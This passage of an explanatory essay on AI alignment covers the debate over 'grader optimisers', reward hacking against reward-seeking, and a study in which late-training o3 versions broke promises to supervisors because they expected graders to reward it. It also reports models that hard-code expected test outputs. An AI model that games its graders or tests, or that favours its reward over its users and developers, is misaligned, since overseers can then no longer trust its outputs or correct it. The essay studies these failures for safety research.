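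Turner also thinks the usual fixes leave the underlying problem in place. An actor with several graders has to fool all of them, but it still tries to. A quantilizer needs a base distribution in which most highly rated plans are sound, and he doubts that anyone has one for ambitious plans. A secure grader for diamonds seems about as hard to build as one for human values, and he takes this as a sign that the problem lies in the design rather than in the goal.

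### A system that wants the thing itself

In the other version of the story, the boy cares about working hard. He also rates his plans and picks one he thinks is good, but he isn't aiming for a high rating. If he noticed that a plan appealed to him only because of a flaw in his judgement, he would have a reason to reject it, since it wouldn't lead to hard work. The boy who wants high ratings would instead have a reason to exploit the flaw.

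Turner therefore does not object to planning or comparing options. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with their brother and chooses the one that sounds most fun is using a grade. They would be a grader optimiser only if their aim in life were to find the plan they would rate most fun.

People also consider few plans, so they seldom find one that they badly overrate, whereas a search through millions probably will. Turner separately argues that searching all possible plans for the highest score would be dangerous even if the system did not value high ratings. Best-of-n with a very large n is a search of this kind.

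Turner admits that he can't say how to give a machine such values perfectly. He points out that some people care about hard work for its own sake, and suggests that praise and sweets at the right moments could help a child become one of them. He thinks the values don't have to be perfect, because they consist of many separate influences on decisions, and weakening one usually leaves the overall behaviour intact.

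### What the alternative also requires

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that this compares a grader with realistic flaws to values that somebody has already instilled successfully. Information about what is good has to get from people into the system, and that process can go wrong in either design. The mother might end up with a boy who values difficult challenges instead of hard work and enrols in ever harder courses while his marks get worse.

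Shah gives a similar example with diamonds. During training, the system holds a picture of diamonds up to a camera, and the trainer mistakes the picture for real diamonds and rewards the system. The system may come to value pictures of diamonds. It would then pursue the wrong thing with all its ability, even with no grader to fool and no wish to fool anyone. Turner's point about weakening one influence among many doesn't help here, because the main influence is directed at the wrong object.

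The system's own judgement can also fail. Suppose it really values diamonds and finds a cheaper manufacturing process that leaves some impurities. It has to decide how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond. A system that is always looking for savings will keep producing borderline cases, and it may settle some of them in a way its designers would reject. Shah argues that the designers and the system, considered together, are at cross-purposes here too.

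He also defends graders. A grader doesn't need protection from errors that the actor cannot find, and it can examine more than the finished plan, including the reasoning behind it and the actor's training history. It could refuse any plan that made the actor much more intelligent without improving the grader to match. Whether it is safe to consider only three plans depends on where they come from. If training has taught the system to propose whatever scores well, overrated plans may be common even among the three.

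Steven Byrnes, who also works on alignment, separated two claims that he thought Turner had conflated. The first is that an agent chooses plans using some internal evaluation. Byrnes considers this almost true by definition, like the claim that people do what they feel motivated to do. The second is that the agent's goal is the evaluation itself, as when a hedonist chooses thoughts for the pleasure of having them. An agent whose picture of the world contains both diamonds and its own evaluator could have either as its goal, and in both cases an evaluator would pick the plan.

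Turner did not disagree with this, and he later added a definition to make clear that he meant the second claim. But Byrnes also objected that if a programmer's idea of a diamond differs from the system's, the system will find plans that satisfy its own idea and not the programmer's. To the programmer, this looks just like exploiting a grader. We can overlook the conflict only if we leave the programmer out of the description.

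In the same discussion, Wei Dai pointed out that people fall for cults and bad ideologies even though they consider few plans and don't aim at ratings. They think up some of these themselves while honestly trying to answer hard questions. An AI that did as much thinking as a whole society might come across many more such ideas.

After these exchanges, Turner and Shah still disagree about two matters. One is whether a grader can keep ahead of the actor. Shah would train a system with the best available grader and, if that grader was strong enough, accept the result even if the system aimed for high ratings from it. Turner would expect such a system to fail eventually.

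The other question is which kind of mistake does more harm. Turner says a grader has to correctly judge every plan the actor ever proposes, whereas a training signal has to be right only about what happens in training. Shah answers that values also have to survive after training, as the system learns more and perhaps modifies itself. He thinks several people would ruin themselves if they could edit their own brains. Neither has evidence about how often slightly wrong values lead to terrible results, so the argument by itself doesn't establish which design is safer.

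### Being selected by a score and aiming at it

Almost every procedure described so far uses a score to select outputs or train a model. Turner's argument applies only if the resulting system also *aims* at the score. For example, best-of-n may return a function that ignores its input because the function passes the test, but the generator that wrote it may have had no information about the test.

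Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, draws the same distinction between reward hacking and *reward-seeking*, which means working out what would be rewarded and acting on it. Either can occur without the other:

| | Seeks reward | Does not seek reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Hacks the reward** | A model writes the expected test results into its code because it concludes that this will score higher | A program in a boat-racing game spins in circles to collect points, with no concept of a reward |
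| **Does the task as intended** | A model considers the same trick but expects a grader to catch it, so it solves the task | A model solves the task without considering its score |

The model at the bottom left is the hardest to detect because its output is what the user wanted, but it would behave differently if it stopped expecting a grader to catch a trick.

Training strengthens whatever accompanies high scores, whatever the reason for it. If a share f of a model's outputs has some trait, a small update of strength λ that favours high scores changes that share by about

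λ · f · (1 − f) · (average score with the trait − average score without it).

With λ = 1, a trait found in 10% of outputs that raises the average score from 0.5 to 0.7 will spread to about 12%. The trait could be a long answer or a habit of reasoning about the grader. Puria (2026) writes in *Puria's Shortform* that rewarding a behaviour also reinforces the motivation that produced it, at the expense of other motivations the model might have acted on.

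Reward-seeking might win this competition because working out what a grader rewards can help in every task, while a habit suited to one kind of task is useless in most others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is initially a million times more likely to follow a local habit than to seek reward. Every 1,000 training steps multiply the strength of each successful tendency by ten, and a total of 10,000 steps is divided equally between the environments.

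| Environments | Growth of each local habit | Growth of reward-seeking | Final odds of reward-seeking against the habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁰ | 1 to 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 10⁵ | 10¹⁰ | 1 to 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 10¹⁰ | 1,000 to 1 |

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a formal framework for measuring such pressures during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more diverse training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to a similar hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if training is diverse enough, and the diversity required follows roughly a power law.

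Trying to do what the user wants also works across environments, so variety alone doesn't favour reward-seeking over good intentions. If all ten graders in the example reward the intended behaviour, the two tendencies grow equally and the odds between them don't change. On this simple model, the danger comes from long training with graders that are sometimes wrong. If one of the ten rewards something else, the odds shift towards reward-seeking by a factor of ten over the 10,000 steps, and by a factor of ten billion over 100,000 steps.

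A model may not be aiming at reward exactly, either. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several similar motivations are at least about as plausible and carry different risks. For instance, a model might want developers to choose it for release, and would then care about its score only when the score affected that choice.

### Measuring what a model aims at

A model that seeks reward and one that serves its developers behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about their graders. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.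 They then gave both copies a coding task that the models could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

The researchers could have described the grader in the prompt, but a capable model may recognise that as a test. In one of their examples, a model decided to side with users because it thought graders would reward that choice.

The method was applied to versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run meant to improve capabilities, with no safety training.

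| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 |

Each time, the leadership preferred the opposite of what the grader favoured, so a model loyal to its developers would have a negative difference. The late version followed the grader instead, and its reasoning sometimes mentioned the conflict first.

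The 87% was close to the late version's rate before it read any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task changed little, possibly because the model already expected this. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty made the model much more honest. Both sets of documents lowered the early version's rate, and Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading about honesty made both copies more honest in general.

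A broader test covered 14 coding evaluations and three matters of style, such as whether to use double quotes. The models increasingly followed the grader over users or developers as training went on, although the trend was stronger in some evaluations than others. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, the results changed comparatively little over training. This counts against the idea that later versions simply absorb documents more readily.

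The researchers also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and a version that others had trained to cheat on tests. Changing the grader's supposed preferences shifted the original model's behaviour towards those preferences by 33 percentage points on average, and the cheating version's by 86. Learning to hack rewards therefore seems to encourage reward-seeking, though the two are distinct.

The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and did not find the effect. This was a project for a training course, and Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform to produce the effect, though nobody has shown this. The o3 versions in the original experiment also lacked the safety training that a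 released model receives, so the results don't show how the released o3 would have behaved.

The study supports the first premise of Turner's argument. He had thought that developers would probably not end up with grader optimisers, even by accident, but the late version of o3 went some way towards becoming one. This doesn't show that a grader's rating was the main or only thing it pursued. The promise experiment doesn't test the fourth premise, because the model did what it believed the grader rewarded and didn't need to find an error in the grader's judgement.

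Højmark and colleagues do not distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means, for instance to avoid being modified. The difference would matter if supervision ended, because a model that wanted approval only as a means would then have no reason to behave well. Training against bad behaviour may not remove either motive, and could just teach the model which behaviour that grader penalises.

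### Knowing what people mean

Much of this dispute began before language models could follow ordinary requests. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered it hopeless to write a goal such as human happiness in computer code, because every term would have to be defined in terms of basic operations. Language models avoid that problem by learning what "happiness" means from how people use the word. Fine-tuning then teaches them to act on requests. People preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters.

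Some optimists concluded in 2026 that aligning AI with human intentions had become tractable. In one example, a child asks a model how to find the farm where their dog went to live, and the model suggests asking their parents. Nobody told the model that the dog was probably dead or that the parents might want to explain this themselves. If a model can infer that much, a rough request may be enough.

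The optimists acknowledge that the problem isn't solved, since users can trick models into ignoring their training and models sometimes misbehave without being tricked. A model fine-tuned only to write insecure code can also become hostile in unrelated conversations.

A fictional dialogue between the pessimist Doomimir and the optimist Simplicia sets out the main objection. Doomimir has always accepted that a powerful AI would understand people, but he doubts that it would care. He compares a well-behaved model to a captive alien actress who learns to play an obedient character. Her performance is evidence that she can act, but not of what she will do after the show.

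Simplicia replies that the actress had goals of her own before anyone captured her, whereas a language model starts with none and learns from examples of how people think and act. She adds that neural networks often generalise better than theory requires. For example, a small network trained on 80% of the problems in one kind of arithmetic learned a method that also solved the rest, although countless other functions would have fitted the training problems equally well. Doomimir answers that existing systems lack the key features of an intelligence more powerful than ours, and that human evolution is a better guide. Natural selection favoured only traits that helped pass on genes, yet people came to want food and sex for their own sake and later invented condoms. He also warns that a language model used to judge plans would be one more grader that a stronger planner could fool.

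The o3 results partly support both of them. The late version understood that it had made a promise and what its developers wanted, but it still broke the promise, so understanding did not ensure the right behaviour. Unlike the actress, though, it didn't start with a hidden purpose. Its preference for the grader grew during training, so developers can measure the change and perhaps prevent it. Simplicia's hopes rest on learning from human examples, whereas the training run that produced this change rewarded results.

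A model can fail on a rough request without having a bad motive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often misread incomplete descriptions, and agents on the freelance projects sometimes understood a requirement but failed to implement it.

In the customer list example, a model might not realise that the order matters, or might realise it but make a mistake in the code. A reward-seeking model could know that the user wants the order kept, be able to keep it, and still return the sorted list because it expects the test to check only for duplicates.
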